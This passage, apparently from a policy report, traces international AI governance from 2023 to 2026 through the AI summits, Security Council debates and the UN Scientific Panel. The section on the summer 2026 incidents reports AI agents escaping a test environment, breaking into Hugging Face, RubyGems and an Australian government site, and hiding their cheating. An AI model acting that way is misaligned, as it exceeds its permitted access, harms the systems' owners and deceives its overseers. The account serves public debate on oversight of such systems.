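France and India co-chaired the third summit and invited many more participants, from over 100 countries. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, deals with access to AI, jobs, energy, market concentration and development. Its signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Like the Global Digital Compact, it covers only civilian uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

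China and India signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of it but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. The American explanation was less direct. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Neither country refused because the text left out extinction. That same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

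More countries joined the Paris statement later, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* puts the total at 61, still without the United States and Britain. India then secured both countries' endorsement for its own declaration by asking for less. The full text in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". On security, the endorsers recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and said a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. China and Russia also endorsed the declaration, and three more countries soon brought the total to 91 countries and organisations.

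The hosts had good reasons to shift the focus from safety to access. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country with little of it gains more from being promised access than from discussing how to restrain models it doesn't own. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that all participants had accepted the aim of making AI resources available to everyone in society, according to *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026). He also expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. *Beyond ‘Safety’* (Kumar, 2026) welcomed the change from a cautionary theme to a desirable one as part of the summits' move to the Global South.

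Concern about present harms also persisted. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) described worries about jobs and child safety as the meeting opened. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI, as he had at the UN the previous September, and urged other countries to adopt and build on American technology. Given that position, a host that wanted an American signature could hardly ask for safety standards.

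In New Delhi, AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, called it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. But Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" and that none of it had reached the official outcome.

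Present harms also lost space in the summit declarations as the fear of catastrophe receded, although critics of the Bletchley Park summit had argued that this fear was crowding them out. The Bletchley declaration mentions human rights, privacy, fairness and bias, while the New Delhi declaration mentions none of these and covers investment and access to AI instead.

### AI Safety Connect

The safety groups responded to this setback by holding their own meetings alongside the official ones. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, two co-founders of The Future Society, started AI Safety Connect at the Paris summit in February 2025. They wanted people to meet more often than once a year, so they hold gatherings about every six months, at each AI summit and at the General Assembly. Their programme combines public panels with closed-door discussions for governments and companies.

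In September 2025, for example, the permanent missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted the New York edition with the UN Development Programme, according to the press release *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (Electronics Media, 2025). The organisers included The Future Society, FAR.AI (an American AI safety research group) and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. They expected roughly 100 senior participants and wanted to put AI safety on a level with climate change and nuclear security. Hodes said that AI safety was no longer a technical issue but "a diplomatic one". The organisers also presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to diplomats that day.

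A mission that co-hosts with a small organisation lends it the country's name and makes its invitations more likely to reach other ambassadors. Singapore and Brazil were also shrewd choices, because Singapore has close ties to both Washington and Beijing, and Brazil gives the subject an advocate among developing countries. CeSIA, which needed a "champion state" for its red lines, would look for one among governments like these.

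The officials in New York were much milder than the scientists who shared their stage, and did not take up the existential framing. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* (2025) describes Bengio warning of AI beyond human control and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, arguing that nobody should build certain systems. Finland's foreign minister spoke about human rights and humanitarian law, Singapore's digital minister about public trust, and a senior Indian official about AI as a force for democratisation.

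The New Delhi edition was larger. AI Safety Connect planned for about 250 people and listed the Future of Life Institute among its funders. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn spoke on one of the panels, so the AI safety movement was partly funding its own advocacy. But that panel also included the digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia, a World Bank vice-president and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records what they said. Tallinn called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence and thought a ban on it was politically possible. Cormann said that developers should "occasionally" pause to test and audit their systems, and he proposed better incident reporting, which might one day lead to an international response centre. Josephine Teo of Singapore said that small states do not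 always get to set the rules for technology developed elsewhere, but can fund testing and work towards common standards.

None of this could have changed the New Delhi declaration, because by 10 February, more than a week before leaders gathered, EU delegations had a revised draft almost identical to the final text (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). AI Safety Connect can reasonably hope to influence later negotiations through the officials it gets to know. For now, its best evidence of influence is that governments agree to appear and sometimes even act as hosts, which is much less than changing a text.

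### Small summits or the UN

The Bletchley Park summit was a good argument for working outside the UN. Sunak's government took about five months to get from announcing the summit to a signed declaration. UN members took about 20 months to get from the first submissions on the Global Digital Compact to its adoption, and by then the co-facilitators had removed its common safety standards. The British hosts also chose who took part in each session. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China did not take part in that session. At the UN, companies cannot negotiate, and no chair could have left China out.

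Besides declarations, the early summits produced an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version was available by May 2024, over a year before the General Assembly created its own Scientific Panel. The governments that met in Seoul also agreed to link their AI safety institutes so that specialists could share methods for testing models. Speed and technical staff matter a great deal to an organisation worried about sudden jumps in AI ability.

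Only 28 of the UN's 193 members signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The rest had no say in the text and have little reason to feel bound by its assumptions. The United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* argue for the UN's Global Dialogue on the grounds that every country, "large and small", should have a voice, and that AI is too important to leave to "a privileged few". The argument is practical as well as moral, because a ban or threshold that covers only some countries would give developers a reason to move to the others.

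The summits also lost much of their advantage as they grew. New Delhi had more than three times as many endorsers as Bletchley Park, and the hosts needed all of them to accept the text, as UN negotiators do when they work by consensus. The New Delhi declaration was weaker than the UN's Global Digital Compact, which at least promises "robust human oversight", a subject the declaration does not mention.

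The summits have no charter or permanent secretariat, so each host can set a new agenda and let the previous summit's commitments lapse, as happened to the Seoul thresholds. Switzerland, the next host after India, can bring loss of control back into the summit text or leave it out. By contrast, the General Assembly can weaken a body it has created only openly, by passing another resolution.

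## The Security Council debates on AI, 2023–2026

The Security Council held four formal debates on AI between July 2023 and September 2026 but adopted nothing at any of them. It is the only UN body that could bind every member state to a rule on frontier AI. Outside speakers first asked for better tests of AI models, and later for licences, verification and a worldwide system for reporting incidents. The United States chaired one of the debates but later rejected global control of AI altogether.

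Each debate began as one country's initiative. The Council's presidency passes to a different member every month, and the president can choose a subject for a high-level meeting and invite outsiders to speak. A safety group that wants to brief the Council therefore needs a sympathetic country in the presidency, much as it needs a friendly mission to get a phrase into a General Assembly text.

### The British and American meetings, 2023 and 2024

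Britain held the Security Council presidency in July 2023, while Sunak's government was preparing the Bletchley Park summit. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the debate on AI, and Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* gives its agenda as AI's "opportunities and risks for international peace and security". The outside briefers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a Chinese professor who co-directed a China–UK research centre on AI ethics.

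Clark said that governments could not trust the handful of big companies racing to sell AI to guarantee its safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). He said that nobody yet understood these systems and that they were prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior". He made the modest request that people develop ways to test what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and where their safety flaws lie. Governments' AI safety institutes later took up roughly this work. Zeng went further and told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

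Guterres supported calls from some states for a new UN body. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* lists his three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. Two years later the General Assembly created a body similar to the climate panel, the easiest of the three for states to accept.

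China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's warning was plainly about losing control of AI. The American warning concerned how governments use AI that works as intended, and China was an obvious target.

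The second formal debate came in December 2024, under an American presidency. Members had also met informally in the meantime. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised a session on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.)

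Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the American meeting, a month before Donald Trump returned to office. It dealt with both opportunities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. The outside briefers were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. LeCun, who has long dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, argued for free, open models that many countries could help to train. Li argued for public investment in research and more collaboration between countries. The Biden administration brought in no one from the groups that fear extinction.

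### The South Korean debate, 2025

President Lee Jae-myung chaired the third debate on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named the outside briefers as Yoshua Bengio, who joined by video, and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. Bengio spoke as head of LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to develop AI that is safe by design. No other briefer in the four debates represented a group of that kind.

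*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the UN's automatic transcript, records Bengio's argument in full. He said that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions. A system that was both more capable than people and badly aligned might permanently escape human control, "putting humanity as a whole at risk". He asked governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

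He asked for much more research into safe AI, government oversight of the companies, and international red lines. Some 200 public figures had called for such red lines that week. He also wanted verification technology, which would let states check that others keep their commitments, because rivals that distrust each other will not sign an agreement they cannot check. He said work on both software and hardware for this was under way.

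Choi instead raised the concern that a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models, and that these models worked badly in many languages other than English. She asked for smaller models that need less data and computing power, shared public infrastructure, and training for researchers from countries that lack these resources. She did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

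Several leaders mentioned existential risk or superintelligence. Lee borrowed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners. He said that if AI did bring about humanity's downfall, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common norms. He also thought it unrealistic to try to reverse technological progress. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called AI both an existential threat and a great opportunity, in a speech mostly about weapons. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon". He went on to warn of new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and accidental escalation, and proposed resilience as the remedy.

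Russia and Belarus, which have few ties to the AI safety movement, made some of the plainest statements about humanity's survival. Russia's representative said that a race to outpace rivals without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, pose "an existential risk to humanity's future". *Open debate of the Security Council*, the United Nations transcript of the resumed session, shows Belarus's foreign minister citing President Alexander Lukashenko's view that self-teaching AI could doom humankind if it spiralled out of control. Both countries also accused Western states of trying to keep the technology for themselves. Existential language can therefore serve quite different purposes, and the number of countries that use it is a poor guide to how many would accept limits on their own AI.

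Guatemala's statement is the most useful for tracing the influence of safety groups. Its foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that repeatedly improves itself, copies itself without human permission or helps to create weapons of mass destruction. These are standard concerns among AI safety researchers, and no other speaker in the available record combined them. This is good evidence that the researchers' ideas had reached the Guatemalan ministry, but it is not clear from the speech who brought them there.

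Most other speakers talked about war, disinformation and exclusion. Several worried about outsiders controlling AI, rather than about anyone losing control of it. Pakistan's defence minister said that in that year's fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and he refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for military AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled that earlier inventions had brought slave ships and gunpowder to Africa.

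The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, reflects this balance. It opens with a possible "existential threat to humanity", but attributes the threat to misuse or weaponisation, especially by armed forces. That sentence does not mention the fear that AI might act against its makers' instructions.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Such behaviour had already occurred by the time France held the presidency in September 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved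 in an incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

On the day of the French meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the site held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

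These incidents are evidence of loss of control, because the agents did things their developers had neither ordered nor prevented. They are much weaker evidence of a danger to humanity's survival, since Hugging Face withstood the attack and nobody has reported deaths or lasting damage. Days before the debate, a UN scientific panel examined the Hugging Face case and found no assurance in it that people could reliably control such agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. The incidents probably did more than any lobbying campaign to bring the heads of AI companies before the Council.

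### What the briefers asked for in 2026

On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The four briefers, none of whom spoke for an AI safety organisation, were Bengio, who now co-chaired the UN's Scientific Panel, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

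Bengio was much blunter than a year earlier. He said that the AI agents had broken out of containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, and that these acts would be crimes if a person did them. He called for licences for frontier AI, which would give governments a say before companies went ahead. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

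Bengio did not accept the claim, often made by companies, that they would slow down if their competitors did. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. It came from the companies' own choices, he argued, and they could slow down if they wanted to. The two American executives unintentionally gave him some support. Altman said that OpenAI had already slowed its development on its own over safety concerns, and Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, so common rules would still matter even if Bengio is right that nobody forces the companies to race.

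**Altman** said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This amounts to a conditional pause, although he did not say who would judge the evidence. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. He also called for more democratic decisions about AI, saying that the most important ones "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments that answer to their own people should help to shape them.

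**Amodei** made the most explicit statement about humanity's survival. If people managed AI badly, he said, it "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He named two dangers, misuse and loss of control, and thought them serious enough for the Security Council and not just for economy or technology ministries. His proposals fell under three headings:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
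- systems for evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their promises;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security.

The ban on biological weapons work is the easiest of these to agree on, since nearly all states already belong to a treaty against such weapons. Verification would be the hardest, because governments would have to let outsiders learn what their most valuable AI systems can do.

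Delangue drew different conclusions from the attack on his company. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted. Restrictions on AI models can therefore hold back defenders as well as attackers, which complicates the safety case for them. Delangue wanted open-source tools to spread more widely and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

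Delangue also objected to the existential framing, arguing that describing AI in human terms and with science-fiction images stokes public fear, and that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions. Altman conceded part of the point when he said that some of what AI developers say sounds like the plot of a bad science-fiction film.

All four briefers had something to gain. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Their confirmation establishes that the incidents happened, but not which remedy is best. Common testing standards would cost OpenAI and Anthropic less than they would cost small competitors, and Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models. Because the briefers' interests differed, their agreement on the need for better incident reporting is significant.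 The Simon Institute had asked for this in its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, but states left it out.

### How the members answered

Two permanent members accepted the warnings as stated. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot said AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN. He also compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the world should regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, to gain its benefits and avoid the worst.

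Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the founders of the technology had given a stark warning. "We cannot ignore them," he told the Council, "because they are right." The published text, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks for rigorous testing, more government access to what companies are doing and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. His proposals were much milder than the warning he endorsed, since they included neither a treaty nor a role for the Council.

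#### The United States

The American position had hardened a year earlier, at the South Korean debate. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He said that "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" were ideological fixations that endangered progress. He spoke the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes.

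Kratsios argued that overregulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He said that citizens, statesmen and sovereign nations should guide the technology, not bureaucrats. The administration also wanted to make American AI the global standard and sell complete packages of it abroad, and a UN body with power over AI could interfere with those plans.

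At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, invoked Vance's Paris speech. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would spoil AI's benefits, as Common Dreams reported. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the administration still opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks, but saw "potential benefits" in cooperating with partners on some issues and was talking to allies about certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

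The summer's incidents did not change US policy. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI but would be careful. The next day Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to halt development or constrain it with new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, adding that countries should share best practices and build up expertise at home.

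Bengio's case for regulation starts from much the same fact, that nobody fully understands these systems. Kratsios concludes that an international regulator would not know what it was doing, while Bengio concludes that the developers don't either and should need a licence to continue. Building national expertise would help with both problems, but it takes time, and it gives a country no say over an AI agent that another country's company is testing.

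Kratsios's objection to centralised control also does not apply to much of what the briefers proposed. A ban on using AI for biological weapons or a duty to notify other countries of serious incidents would not put any UN official in charge of AI. Helberg's remarks suggest that Washington might accept similar measures with its allies, outside the UN.

#### China

China never objected to the Council discussing AI. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in 2025 that the Council had an "indispensable" part in managing the risks and that the UN as a whole should play the central role in governing AI. He asked that AI remain under human control. He warned of an arms race, autonomous weapons and misuse by terrorists and criminals, but did not mention extinction.

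Much of Ma's speech was about access to technology. He criticised countries that break supply chains, stretch the concept of national security and build "high fences around a small yard". Chinese officials use this phrase for American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. He also promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. China has good reason to prefer the UN, because developing countries have a large majority there and Beijing can present restrictions on technology as an injustice to all of them.

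At the French meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to "attach equal importance to development and security". He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. This sounds closer to the safety groups' demands than anything Kratsios said, and China does regulate AI at home, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated content. But "equal importance" also means that security should not come first. Ma's speech set no limit on how capable a model may become, and the published accounts of Fu's mention none. As long as Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can support them in general terms without having to show which ones it would accept. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI directly at the White House the day after the debate.

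### What the Council could do

None of the four debates produced a resolution or even a presidential statement, a weaker text that all 15 members must accept. The closest thing to an outcome was a statement on AI and international security that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, at the end of its two-year term. According to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, it recognised both AI's potential and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly. The statement represented only those four countries, all members of the European Union.

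The UN Charter would allow the Council to do much more. Under Chapter VI, it can investigate any situation that might lead to friction between countries and recommend a solution. Under Chapter VII, it can determine that something is a threat to the peace and then order sanctions or, as a last resort, authorise force. Its decisions bind states, not companies, so it could regulate OpenAI or Anthropic only by requiring governments to do so.

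Any permanent member can veto nearly all of this. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, are exempt, so the Council can debate AI even when a permanent member objects. But a binding text on the Hugging Face attack, for example, would have concerned an American company, and the United States, whose government rejects global regulation, would have had to vote for it or abstain.

Russia has a more basic objection. Its representative said in 2025 that he could not see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security, and that 15 members, too many of them Western, should not write rules for everyone. Russia preferred bodies open to all states, and in 2026 it insisted that each country decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. The complaint about membership has some force, and it is not only Russia's. The Stimson Center finds it ironic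 that a Council whose permanent seats reflect the world of 1945 must deal with a technology that moves faster than diplomacy. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the Council is "wired for purpose".

The objection about the mandate has become harder to defend. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had argued in the same debate that an AI incident could easily cause a misunderstanding between states and escalate into conflict, and that the Council might have to coordinate the response. Nine months later, an American company's agent got into an Australian government website. There was little danger of a crisis because Australia and the United States are close allies, but the same intrusion between India and Pakistan could have caused one.

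The Council also has a precedent for a binding rule on this type of danger. In 2004, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council acted against a general danger, without waiting for a particular attack. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could take the same form, with each government enforcing it on companies in its territory. That would leave national governments in charge, as both the United States and Russia demand, but it would not address the loss of human control over AI that Bengio warned the Council about.

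## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025–2026

In the Global Digital Compact, states promised a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue. They left open who would sit on the panel, how often it would report and what governments would do with its findings, and spent most of 2025 negotiating these points. The panel published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio and his fellow co-chair told governments that nobody can guarantee human control of the most advanced AI systems, but declined to say what governments should do about it.

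### What resolution 79/325 created

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and write one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The resolution gives them no power to test AI models or to demand data from companies. Their report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to the one the UN's climate panel uses.

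Anyone with the right expertise could apply to join the panel through an open call. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

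The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", where the panel presents its report. The Dialogue's seven topics include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity-building, human rights, open AI models and "robust human oversight", a phrase that states took from the Compact. The resolution does not mention loss of control, catastrophe or extinction.

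Outside groups have a formal place in the Dialogue's plenary but not on the panel, which may consult external experts informally. Camelli and de Mooij of New York University point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the UN set aside no new money for the Dialogue, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff. The resolution invites foundations and companies to contribute, on condition that the sums are public.

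Both bodies must keep to the "non-military domain", as the Compact does, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or the chance that an army loses control of an AI system.

According to the UN General Assembly's record, the resolution passed without a vote. The United States allowed it to pass, a month before it rejected centralised control of AI in the Security Council.

### From the zero draft to the resolution

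The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiation as co-facilitators. Outside groups had three weeks in February 2025 to submit written proposals and were consulted once that month, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. They had an information session in April, after the zero draft came out. States went through that draft five times before the co-facilitators revised it.

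| Text (2025) | Who chooses the panel | Exchanges with the Assembly | Later text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Not specified | None |
| First revision, 15 May | Independent committee of 20 appoints 40 members | Twice a year, in a new "Plenary on AI" | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40; Assembly appoints | Once a year | Chapter in the Compact's 2027 review |
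| Third revision, 24 June | The same | Up to twice a year | Separate resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | Up to twice a year | Negotiated declaration |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same | Up to twice a year | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

The zero draft came closest to what a group worried about sudden jumps in AI ability would want. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a small expert committee that would direct the work and a larger, more political committee that would assist it. The experts would assess AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, through "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field".

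States had removed "capabilities" from the panel's mandate by the first revision, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarises, and "timely" by the second. They had removed early warning from the Compact in much the same way a year earlier. The panel can still publish a brief whenever it likes, but it lost the duty to keep pace with the technology.

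The military exclusion became firmer with each draft. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only recalled that the Compact covers civilian matters. The third stated that the resolution "does not touch" military AI, and the fourth extended the exclusion to everything the two bodies do.

On 17 July the co-facilitators put the fourth revision under the silence procedure, giving states until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde, 2025). That revision provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for AI governance, and outside groups could also have endorsed the declaration. The text changed before adoption, and in the final resolution the Assembly only asked the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations on "common understandings". This was a loss for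 an organisation that wants a treaty, because a negotiated declaration would have given it a text to amend.

### What outside groups asked for

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI wanted an expert panel that could work quickly. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, built on the zero draft, using lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. They suggested that each working group report on its own subject and update its findings six months later. They also suggested a second advisory council for civil society and a few places in each working group for experts with ties to industry. The resolution includes none of these proposals. It allows working groups, but the zero draft had already provided for them.

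Human-rights groups cared more about who took part. ECNL (2025), a European organisation that defends civic freedoms, argued that both new bodies would need civil society's documentation of how AI affects people's rights. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, wanted the panel to make policy recommendations and to study how AI is connected to economic power and labour. States decided against policy recommendations. The word "non-prescriptive" entered the draft resolution in the second revision, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

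That revision also drew the most detailed public objection, *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, which the British digital-rights group Global Partners Digital published on 17 June 2025. The group had liked the first revision, which included an independent appointment committee and opened the whole Dialogue to everyone. It called the second "a clear regression" because governments would control appointments and outside groups would be confined to one plenary segment. The group also warned that excluding military uses might leave out many systems with both civilian and military purposes, such as surveillance tools. It found no link to the UN's human-rights mechanisms, including the periodic review of each country's record.

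Global Partners Digital got little of what it asked for. States required disclosure of interests, which the second revision had only encouraged, but they left appointments with the Secretary-General and the Assembly and added no link to the human-rights bodies. The group had also urged states to keep the Dialogue away from "purely state negotiated outcomes". Rights groups and supporters of a treaty want incompatible things here, because only states can negotiate a treaty.

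The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, was more successful. Together with China, it refused to support the second revision and asked for arrangements that put help for developing countries first. The second revision had cut the Dialogue's mandate on such help to two words, "capacity gaps". A week after Global Partners Digital reported the refusal, the third revision expanded those words into a provision on access to AI, high-performance computing and skills, and added a paragraph on capacity-building. The timing is good evidence that the bloc influenced the text, and lobbying is hardly needed to explain that influence because the G77 has a majority of the votes.

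The outcome also suited business. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel would do no new research, and the next draft confined it to "existing research". The ICC also wanted the Dialogue to produce no negotiated text. Governments had their own reasons for both limits, so the match is only suggestive of ICC influence.

Members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) that their proposal for an international panel "informed" the UN advisory body's recommendations. The dates do not support this claim, because Guterres had already named the climate panel as a possible model to the Security Council in July 2023. He appointed the advisory body that October, and the group sent its proposal while the body was at work.

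### The members and their co-chairs

The open call for the scientific panel ran until 31 October 2025 and listed AI safety as a core field of expertise, along with machine learning and robotics (CADE, *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). More than 2,600 people from 140 countries applied, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026).

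Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes the appointment of the panel's 40 members as the start of the first global scientific body on AI's effects. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, this time by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

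The panel's members come from 37 countries and include physicians, economists, physicists and a philosopher. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her defence of press freedom. Bengio also heads LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and had asked the Security Council for red lines on AI in 2025. His position gives the safety movement a far better place in the UN system than Jaan Tallinn's seat on the earlier advisory body did. Bengio is among the most cited computer scientists alive and any such panel would have wanted him, so his appointment is not evidence that lobbying put him there.

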